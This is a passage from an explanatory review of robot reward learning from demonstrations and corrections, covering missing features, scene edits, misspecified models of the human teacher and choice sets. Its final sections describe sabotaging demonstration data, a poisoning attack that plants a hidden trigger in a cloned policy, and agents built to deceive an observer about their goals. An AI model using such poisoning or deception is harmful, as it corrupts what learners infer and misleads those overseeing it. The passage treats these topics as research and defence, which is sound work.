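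*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot has features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It calculates the probability of each combination of 19 sets of feature weights and nine levels of confidence. Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to the table with different goals in mind.

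| Participants' goal | On the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from their own body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| Keep away from their own body, with the person in a different position | No | A confident preference for avoiding the laptop from some demonstrations, low confidence from others |
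| Keep close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 |

The third row shows the method's main weakness. The cup's start and end points were unchanged, but the person was in a different position, and some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. Those paths looked like careful demonstrations of avoiding the laptop, a preference the robot could already represent. A longer list of features makes such coincidences more likely, because some wrong combination of weights will fit almost any single demonstration, and only varied demonstrations can rule out all the wrong combinations.

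In the last row, the robot had the right feature, but people did not optimise it in the way the formula assumed. The path that minimises total distance from the table drops to it at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot cannot tell whether low confidence comes from a missing feature or from a false model of how people choose.

Even when the method works perfectly, it only keeps a correction from changing weights that were already right. The robot still has no laptop feature, so it will pass over the laptop on the next trip and the owner will have to push it again.

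### Showing the robot what it is missing

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot with low confidence asks its owner for "feature traces", in which the owner guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The robot could instead train a neural network to infer the whole reward from full demonstrations, but a demonstration mixes together everything the owner cares about.

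A neural network learns to give each state s a feature value φ(s) between 0 and 1. For two states in the same trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. Training applies the noisily rational rule for comparing two trajectories to these pairs of states, using φ in place of the reward.

The training also treats the starts of all traces as equal to one another, and does the same for the ends. Ten traces of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, give 7,410 pairs within traces and 90 pairs of starts or ends. These 7,500 comparisons are far from independent, but the owner has to make only ten short movements to produce them.

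The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the earlier push it could not explain to update that weight. It needs the push because a trace shows how a feature varies but not how much the owner cares about it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore classes feature traces as purely supplementary feedback.

In three tasks with a real arm, Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations. They used as many traces as demonstrations, and the demonstrations were longer. The rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true ones on 10,000 test states, many far from any trace. They also led to better motions between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. Adding traces kept reducing the error, while adding demonstrations had no consistent effect.

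Because of the pandemic, the user study took place in a simulator, where 12 people with technical backgrounds dragged an arm with a cursor. The participants' features had somewhat larger errors than the researchers', but the difference was not significant (p = 0.096). When the researchers supplied the pushes that set the weights, the participants' features still led to more accurate rewards than expert demonstrations on the real arm.

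The researchers had told these participants which feature to teach. An owner who pushes a robot's arm on instinct may find it harder to say what was wrong, and some features, such as comfort, have no obvious start and end. The network also learned spurious correlations when its input included both positions and orientations, so the researchers trained each feature on only one or the other.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) applies feature traces before the robot starts work. The person teaches each feature separately, then gives demonstrations that show how to combine them.

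### When the laptop moves

A learned laptop feature can also stop working when somebody moves the laptop, because it depends on the positions of everything in the training scene. If a vase stood on the laptop during training, the robot cannot distinguish which of the two the owner wanted it to avoid. When the laptop moves and the vase stays, the robot may pass over the laptop, and the owner's push then produces low confidence, as it would if the feature were missing. Asking for new traces after every such push would fill the list with near-duplicate features and create more chances for spurious correlations.

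In 2023, Lourenço and colleagues proposed a way to tell the two cases apart. The robot first works out how far the laptop has moved, and then follows these steps:

1. It shifts both its planned trajectory and the corrected one back by the same distance, so that they pass the laptop's old position in the way they really passed the new one.
2. It computes the feature counts of the shifted trajectories.
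3. For each feature, it finds the smallest push that would have produced the change in that count, and calculates its confidence as before.
4. If the confidence is high for some feature, that feature belongs to the laptop, and the robot moves it to the laptop's new position. If the confidence is low for all of them, the feature really is missing, and the robot asks the person to teach it.

To evaluate the moved feature near the laptop's new position, the robot looks up the feature's old value for the matching arm position near the laptop's old position. Lourenço and colleagues call this data augmentation because it extends the feature to states outside its training data without more work from the person. (Their printed formula subtracts the shift from the laptop's old position, which gives the new position again. It should add the shift to the new position.) The robot then uses the same push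 to update the feature's weight.

One demonstration of the method used a simulated arm with a laptop and a vase. Near the laptop's new position, the laptop and vase features both had counts of zero on the planned and corrected trajectories, so neither could explain the push. After the shift, the laptop count was 20.13 for the planned trajectory and 18.6 for the corrected one, while the vase count was still zero for both. The vase count needed no push to stay the same, so the robot had little confidence in that feature. For the laptop feature, the smallest push that would produce the corrected count equalled the actual push, so the robot moved the laptop feature and left the vase feature where it was.

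This single example shows that the calculation works in a clean case, but not how often the diagnosis is right. Lourenço and colleagues report no error rates and no comparison with asking for new traces. They also assume that each push concerns one feature and that the robot knows which object moved. If it doesn't know, it can try several possible shifts, but each extra attempt adds another chance of a coincidental match. Somebody also has to choose the threshold between low and high confidence.

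### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When someone drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the table's edge also change, so the robot has to guess which change mattered. The person could avoid some of this guesswork by moving the laptop instead. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) keeps the robot's motion fixed and lets the person edit the scene until that motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, the edit must be about the object that moved. The paper's method, FERRET, learns features from traces in which either the motion or the scene changes. A person can give these traces in a virtual scene without risking a real laptop.

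The study compared the original feature-trace network with two new designs in three scenarios. A "relational" model receives the arm's position relative to each object, along with properties such as whether a cup is open. Two versions of a "graph" model learn such relations themselves and can also represent relations between objects. In the first scenario, the arm had to avoid a laptop. In the second, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop during training, and the laptop was moved for the test. In the third, the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup.

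| Scenario | What moved | Original network | Relational model | Graph models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Arm | Learned the feature | Learned the feature | Learned it, one of them with more data |
| Laptop | Laptop | Found only small areas over the laptop | Learned the feature | Marked too wide an area |
| Laptop and harmless cup | Arm | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Laptop and harmless cup | Laptop | Failed | Came close to the true feature | Marked too wide an area |
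| Open or closed cup | Arm | Learned the same feature for both | Less accurate for the closed cup | Almost no error for the closed cup |

The second scenario is the best evidence for editing the scene. After traces that moved the arm, every model placed the feature near the original position of the laptop and the cup. Moving only the laptop separated it from the cup, and the relational model could then place the feature near the laptop's new position. The third scenario used no scene edits, so it tests the models rather than the new kind of feedback.

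No model did best in every scenario. The relational model was the most consistent in the first two because the researchers had already chosen the relevant relations for it, but the graph models handled the open and closed cups better.

Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and ran each test with five random seeds. They have not yet studied whether other people would think of moving the laptop, or when those people would prefer to move the arm. A scene edit can also be ambiguous, because moving the laptop away from the arm may also move it away from a cup of water. Like the earlier feature traces, these edits teach the feature but not its weight. The researchers suggest that an edit that stops exactly where the motion becomes acceptable could also reveal the weight, but they have not tested this.

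### Features that people demonstrate carelessly

A robot may have the right feature and still learn little about it. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether this person doesn't care about the laptop or was just not paying attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this by giving each feature its own level of attention βᵢ:

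P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + βₙθₙΦₙ(ξ))

If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations are equally likely for any value of θᵢ.

Their robot first uses a large language model to remove features that are probably irrelevant to the task, such as distance from an apple. It then looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with the variance in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator either cared about that feature or ignored it, and picks the set of features that the demonstrator most probably neglected. Finally, the robot explains what it is unsure about, such as how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.

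When the robot learns from the combined data, it gives the neglected features a low βᵢ in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones. In the toy coffee task, suppose ten careless trips split evenly between the two routes, and four of five careful ones then go around the laptop. If the robot treats all fifteen trips alike, 9 of them go around the laptop and it infers a weight of 0.41. If it sets β to 0 for the careless trips and 1 for the careful ones, it infers a weight of ln 4, or 1.39.

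In simulation, this method generally recovered more reward than asking about random features. The advantage varied when the first ten demonstrations neglected two features instead of one. It was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other features often did well on height too.

Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug. Before giving new demonstrations, they either heard a general request, watched the robot's current attempt and then heard a general request, or heard an explanation that named the neglected feature. The explanation raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average. The general request lowered it by 0.018 on its own and by 0.016 when people watched the robot first.

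Most of this benefit seems to come from the weighting. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the other demonstrations did. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three groups, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation still matters in practice, because without it the robot has no good reason to assume people were attending to that feature.

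The explanation changed what people did, but not always as intended. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others moved as far away as they could. Their distances from the laptop therefore varied more than after a general request. The detection method treats high variance as a sign of neglect, so a robot that ran the same test on these new demonstrations might ask about the laptop again.

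The study did not test the detection step with people, because the researchers always named the right feature. Participants reported about the same workload in all three conditions. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred the general request.

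## When the teacher is wrong, misread or hostile

A robot that has every feature it needs can still learn the wrong reward. Its teacher may be mistaken about what the owner wants, or the robot may misinterpret good examples. Some teachers may want the robot to fail.

### Editing towards the wrong target

Correctional learning requires a teacher with a correct, "or at least a good", model of the system. Lourenço and colleagues (2021) suggest that a teacher with an imperfect estimate should edit the data to match it. The quality of the edits then depends on the quality of the estimate.

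Suppose the coffee robot's owner goes around the laptop on 80% of trips, and does so in 80 of 100 recordings. The teacher wrongly believes the share is 70%.

| Edits allowed | Trips around the laptop | Inferred weight | Error in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 5 | 75 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

A small budget limits the damage here. With a large budget, the robot would infer a weight of 0.85 from almost any set of 100 recordings. Its estimate would have almost no variance, so low variance doesn't indicate whether the teacher is right.

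Unedited recordings have the opposite problem: they vary by chance, but they are right on average if the demonstrator behaves as the robot assumes. For a true share p, their mean squared error is p(1 − p)/N. If the teacher's target is off by δ and the budget is large enough to reach it, the squared error is about δ². The raw recordings are therefore better once

N > p(1 − p)/δ²

For the owner with a share of 80%, a target that is off by 10 percentage points is worse than raw data once there are more than 16 recordings. A target that is off by 5 points is worse once there are more than 64.

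The teacher does not know δ, but may know where the target came from. Suppose the teacher has watched 40 earlier trips and the robot has ten new ones. The teacher's estimate of the share is typically off by 0.063 and the robot's by 0.126. Averaging all 50 trips gives an error of 0.057, so the teacher should edit towards that average rather than the older estimate alone. If the robot has 1,000 new trips, the teacher should leave the recordings almost unchanged.

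A teacher who needs ten edits to reach the target should also doubt the target. If the true share of trips that go around the laptop were 70%, the chance of seeing 80 or more in 100 would be only about 2%.

### When the robot knows it has a teacher

A robot that knows a teacher edited its data can draw much stronger conclusions from the data. Suppose 8 of 10 recorded trips go around the laptop. If these are ordinary trips, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share of the owner's trips that go around it runs from 44% to 97%. If a teacher who knows the true share could make unlimited edits, the share must be between 75% and 85%, because otherwise the teacher would have chosen a number other than 8.

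The same reasoning goes wrong if there was no such teacher. An owner whose true share is 60% has about a one in six chance of going around the laptop on at least eight of ten trips. If that happened, the robot would be certain that the share was at least 75%.

A literal person just does the task, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that inform the robot. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) asks whether it is safer for a robot to mistake a pedagogic person for a literal one or the reverse.

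In their example, a robot watches someone walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person chooses grass or pavement with equal probability, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, and the robot started out considering both possibilities equally likely, a robot that assumes the person is literal puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain of it. The first robot's conclusion is in the right direction but too weak if the person is actually pedagogic, whereas the second robot can become certain of something false if the person is actually literal.

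Milli and Dragan proved a general ranking for tasks in which the person and the robot share a payoff, as in cooperative IRL. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal person and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff, which can be either reward or accuracy:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and third inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it models. The second follows from the assumption that a person who tries to teach the literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't. Interpreting a teacher literally is therefore never worse than interpreting a literal person as a teacher.

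By the same ranking, a pedagogic robot should do best with people who are teaching. Milli and Dragan checked this with demonstrations from 60 people, taken from one of Ho and colleagues' experiments. Participants crossed grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points, giving eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for its own moves, while the other also earned the points of a learner who would see the demonstration.

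Even with people who were teaching, the literal robot guessed the reward slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot, though the difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

The model of pedagogic people was good by the standards of cognitive science, but it described only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. In simulations where 30% of teachers behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead after that drop, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

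Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers better did not help it infer rewards. Milli and Dragan also constructed a case where the model that predicts behaviour better infers rewards less accurately. This happens because the robot has a false prior. It treats two rewards as equally likely when one occurs twice as often as the other, and the worse model's error happens to offset that mistake. With the correct prior, the better predictor also infers rewards more accurately.

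A teacher who corrects demonstrations usually plans the edits for a literal learner, one that takes the edited demonstrations at face value. If the learner starts to account for the editing, the edits no longer have the effect the teacher calculated.

### What the person could not show

Interpreting a demonstration also requires knowing what else the person could have done. Z(θ) in the noisily rational model sums over those alternatives, which researchers call the choice set.

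Suppose the coffee robot's owner uses an awkward joystick and can move the cup no farther than 20 centimetres from the laptop. The robot assigns equal probability to two possible rewards, +0.1 and −0.1 per centimetre of distance. The owner wants the cup far from the laptop and demonstrates 20 centimetres every time.

| Distances the robot thinks the owner could show | Probability of "keep away" after one demonstration | After five |
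|---|---|---|
| 10 or 20 cm (correct) | 73% | 99.3% |
| 10, 20, 30 or 40 cm | 27% | 0.7% |
| 20 cm only | 50% | 50% |

The robot with the short list learns nothing from the demonstrations, while the robot with the overlong list becomes more certain of the wrong answer with each one, because it expects an owner who wanted distance to choose 40.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, proved that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates what a person can do becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it keeps its prior. The proof assumes that the person always picks the best available trajectory, that the robot's list of trajectories includes that one, and that no two trajectories have the same reward.

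Waiting for the person to reveal their limits takes too long, because people trying to teach avoid their worst options. In one of the paper's examples, a person can tilt a mug or turn it over. Even after 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen the mug turned over is at most 29%.

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot therefore generates alternatives that the person could almost certainly have produced. Some are noisy copies of the demonstration, some need fewer joystick commands, and some hold the commands steadier. Ten students tested the method on a real robot arm in three tasks that the researchers had made hard to demonstrate. In one, moving a coffee cup across the table also tilted the cup. The method gave smaller errors in the reward weights and less regret than either Bayesian IRL with all trajectories as alternatives or a version that used only noisy copies.

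This approach risks making the robot overcorrect. If the owner wants exactly 20 centimetres, a robot that compares 20 only with 10 will infer that more distance is better and go to 40.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, seem to recommend the opposite. They simulated people with randomly chosen options on four grids, measured regret relative to a robot that knew the right choice set, and advised designers to err towards a large set.

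| Robot's list of options | Could the person show the best option on either list? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour. In the last row, the person's least bad option can be the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot then infers the opposite of the true reward.

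The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A long list helps slightly when people can demonstrate the best behaviour and does harm when they cannot. Jonnavittula and Losey were designing for people with disabilities and difficult controls, who often cannot demonstrate it. A list that is too short but contains the demonstration always falls in the first row, where the average harm was small.

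### Small errors in the model of the person

Choice sets are one part of a behavioural model, the robot's assumption about how a reward leads to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in that model are harmless. They assumed unlimited data and a learner that finds a reward that exactly reproduces the observed behaviour under its own model.

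A learner that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error, but one that applies the noisily rational model to single actions tolerates some. If the person's best actions are also their most frequent ones, the learned reward has the right optimal behaviour. If the only mistake is the assumed amount of noise, the learned reward also ranks all policies correctly. In a 2026 analysis, Villin and colleagues likewise found that a wrong noise level only rescales the reward.

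None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount on later rewards or a wrong assumption about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that even a nearly correct discount need not lead to a nearly correct result, contrary to their tentative expectation in 2022.

The reason is the "potential", the number attached to each state that cancels out of every decision. Suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone with a discount of 0.90, the later penalty is equivalent to 900 at entry, so the visit is worth nothing. A robot that assumes a discount of 0.89 values the penalty at 890 and the visit at +10. When the person doesn't seek out the state, the robot infers an additional dislike worth −10. If the person's real preferences are worth about 1, this mistakenly inferred dislike outweighs them.

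Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when they are opposite. If the assumed discount or the assumed effects of actions are even slightly wrong, no method can guarantee a distance below 0.5. They call this distance nearly orthogonal, but by their definition it is an angle of 60 degrees.

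They also proved that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a small reward error after a small change in behaviour. In the toy coffee task, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 represent opposite preferences, yet the owner goes around the laptop on 50.25% of trips with the first and 49.75% with the second.

These results are about guarantees over very large sets of rewards. In the example with weights of ±0.01, the owner hardly cares, and the discount example depends on a strange reward. A short list of features can exclude both. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

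Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by assuming more. They first constructed a bad case of their own, in which a tiny change in a person's behaviour causes a huge error in the weights, but the change has to target exactly the actions in the data. They then proved that

E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ̃ is the inferred weights and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the robot's model of it, averaged over the states the person visits. The proof assumes that the data identify a unique reward. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the weights change, and it must be above zero for both the person and the model.

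In the toy task, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the allowed weights, where p is the share of trips around the laptop. If the weights lie between −2 and 2, c is 0.105. Widening the range to between −5 and 5 lowers c to 0.0066 and makes the bound 16 times looser. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who almost always make the same choice.

In Hong and colleagues' simulations, errors in the inferred reward grew gradually as the simulated people became more short-sighted, more overconfident about their control, or less practised. They also recorded ten people playing the game Lunar Lander, many of whom crashed because they misjudged gravity. The robot's reward estimate improved as its model of the players came closer to how they behaved. However, each test had only one unknown reward parameter, which left little room for the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate exploit.

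In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a person was noisily rational hurt the robot's inference much more than the person's irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A robot that assumes the person plans ahead infers that the nearby reward is at least comparable to the distant one.

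More data does not fix errors caused by a wrong model of the teacher. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a learner with a false behavioural model still has a well-defined reward to estimate, but that reward may not be the person's. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) shows this for a demonstrator who is still learning. Using the wrong model of the demonstrator left an error even when the observer knew the exact probability of every choice. Most earlier models of imperfect people do not cover demonstrators who are still learning because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes, they assume that behaviour stays fixed over time.

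### Edits meant to harm

Lourenço and colleagues remark in their first paper on correctional learning that the same algorithms could hinder a learner by "essentially, flipping a sign". They were thinking of privacy, where someone doesn't want an observer to estimate a system accurately, but the remark applies equally to sabotage.

Suppose 80 of 100 recorded trips go around the laptop. With ten edits, a saboteur can lower the weight the robot gives to avoiding the laptop from 1.39 to 0.85, or raise it to 2.20. It takes 31 edits to make the robot prefer the route over the laptop. The same number of edits has less effect on a larger dataset, which limits a helpful teacher but also protects against a hostile one. With 1,000 recordings, ten edits change the weight by only about 0.06.

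That protection disappears if a single edit can be arbitrarily large. A maximum-entropy learner uses only average feature counts, so changing one of 100 counts from 130 to 10,130 raises the average by 100. The robot can reject distances that its arm could never reach, but this test can't catch plausible edits. If someone may have altered up to ten of the 100 trips and the robot has no other information about the edits, the original share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and no algorithm can narrow that range from the edited trips alone.

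Most work on poisoned demonstrations concerns imitation. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), the attacker changes what the robot sees in some training examples but leaves the recorded actions unchanged. The robot learns to associate a hidden trigger with one action, and the attacker can later use the trigger to cause that action, such as accelerating at a red light. Checking the demonstrated actions would not reveal the attack. An attack on reward inference instead changes the goal that the robot pursues in every situation.

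The defences also come mainly from imitation learning. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) uses robust statistics and allows an adversary to change samples in any way, as long as fewer than half are changed. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021) reports better performance than ordinary behaviour cloning and IRL when some demonstrations are adversarial. Neither result guarantees that a robot will recover the right reward weights.

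The clearest measurements for reward inference come from agents that hide their goals from an observer. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) designed a radar that chooses slightly worse actions so that an adversary reconstructs its strategy poorly. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) designed agents that could make an observer infer any reward other than the true one, infer a specific false reward, or find a true and a false reward equally plausible. In their tests, the deceptive agents still earned at least 98% of the best possible reward.

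A robot that copied such an agent on the same task would lose very little reward. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 10 and going around the laptop adds 0.2. An owner who always goes over the laptop, and a robot that imitates this owner, each lose about 2% of the reward. But a robot that infers a reward from the owner's behavior would wrongly infer that the owner dislikes detours around laptops. On a table where the detour is worth 50 times as much, the robot would lose 10 units of reward by going over the laptop. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) also found that deceptive demonstrations expose limits of IRL, and called for more research on them.

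### Modelling the editor or keeping the originals

A learner could try to undo the teacher's influence by modelling it, but it would need to know the teacher's budget, how accurate the teacher's target is, which learning rule the teacher had in mind, and whether the teacher means to help. The edited data cannot supply all of this. If 70 of 100 trips go around the laptop, the owner's share may be 70%, or it may be 80% and a saboteur changed ten trips. Skalse and Abate cite a related 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner cannot infer both a reward and a behavioural model from one data set by preferring the simplest combination. The robot needs outside evidence, such as trips the owner has checked.

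Keeping the original recordings requires less guesswork. If seven of ten original trips went around the laptop and the teacher raised that to eight with edits left over, the robot learns that the teacher's target is between 75% and 85%. It can then weigh this opinion against the raw data. If the teacher had no edits left, the robot learns only that the target is at least 75%.

But somebody has to record the originals before they reach the teacher, for example with the robot's own sensors. If the teacher edited the data to protect someone's privacy, giving the learner the originals would undo that protection. The originals also don't help with demonstrators like Kim and colleagues' deceptive agents, because the behaviour itself was misleading and nobody edited the recordings.
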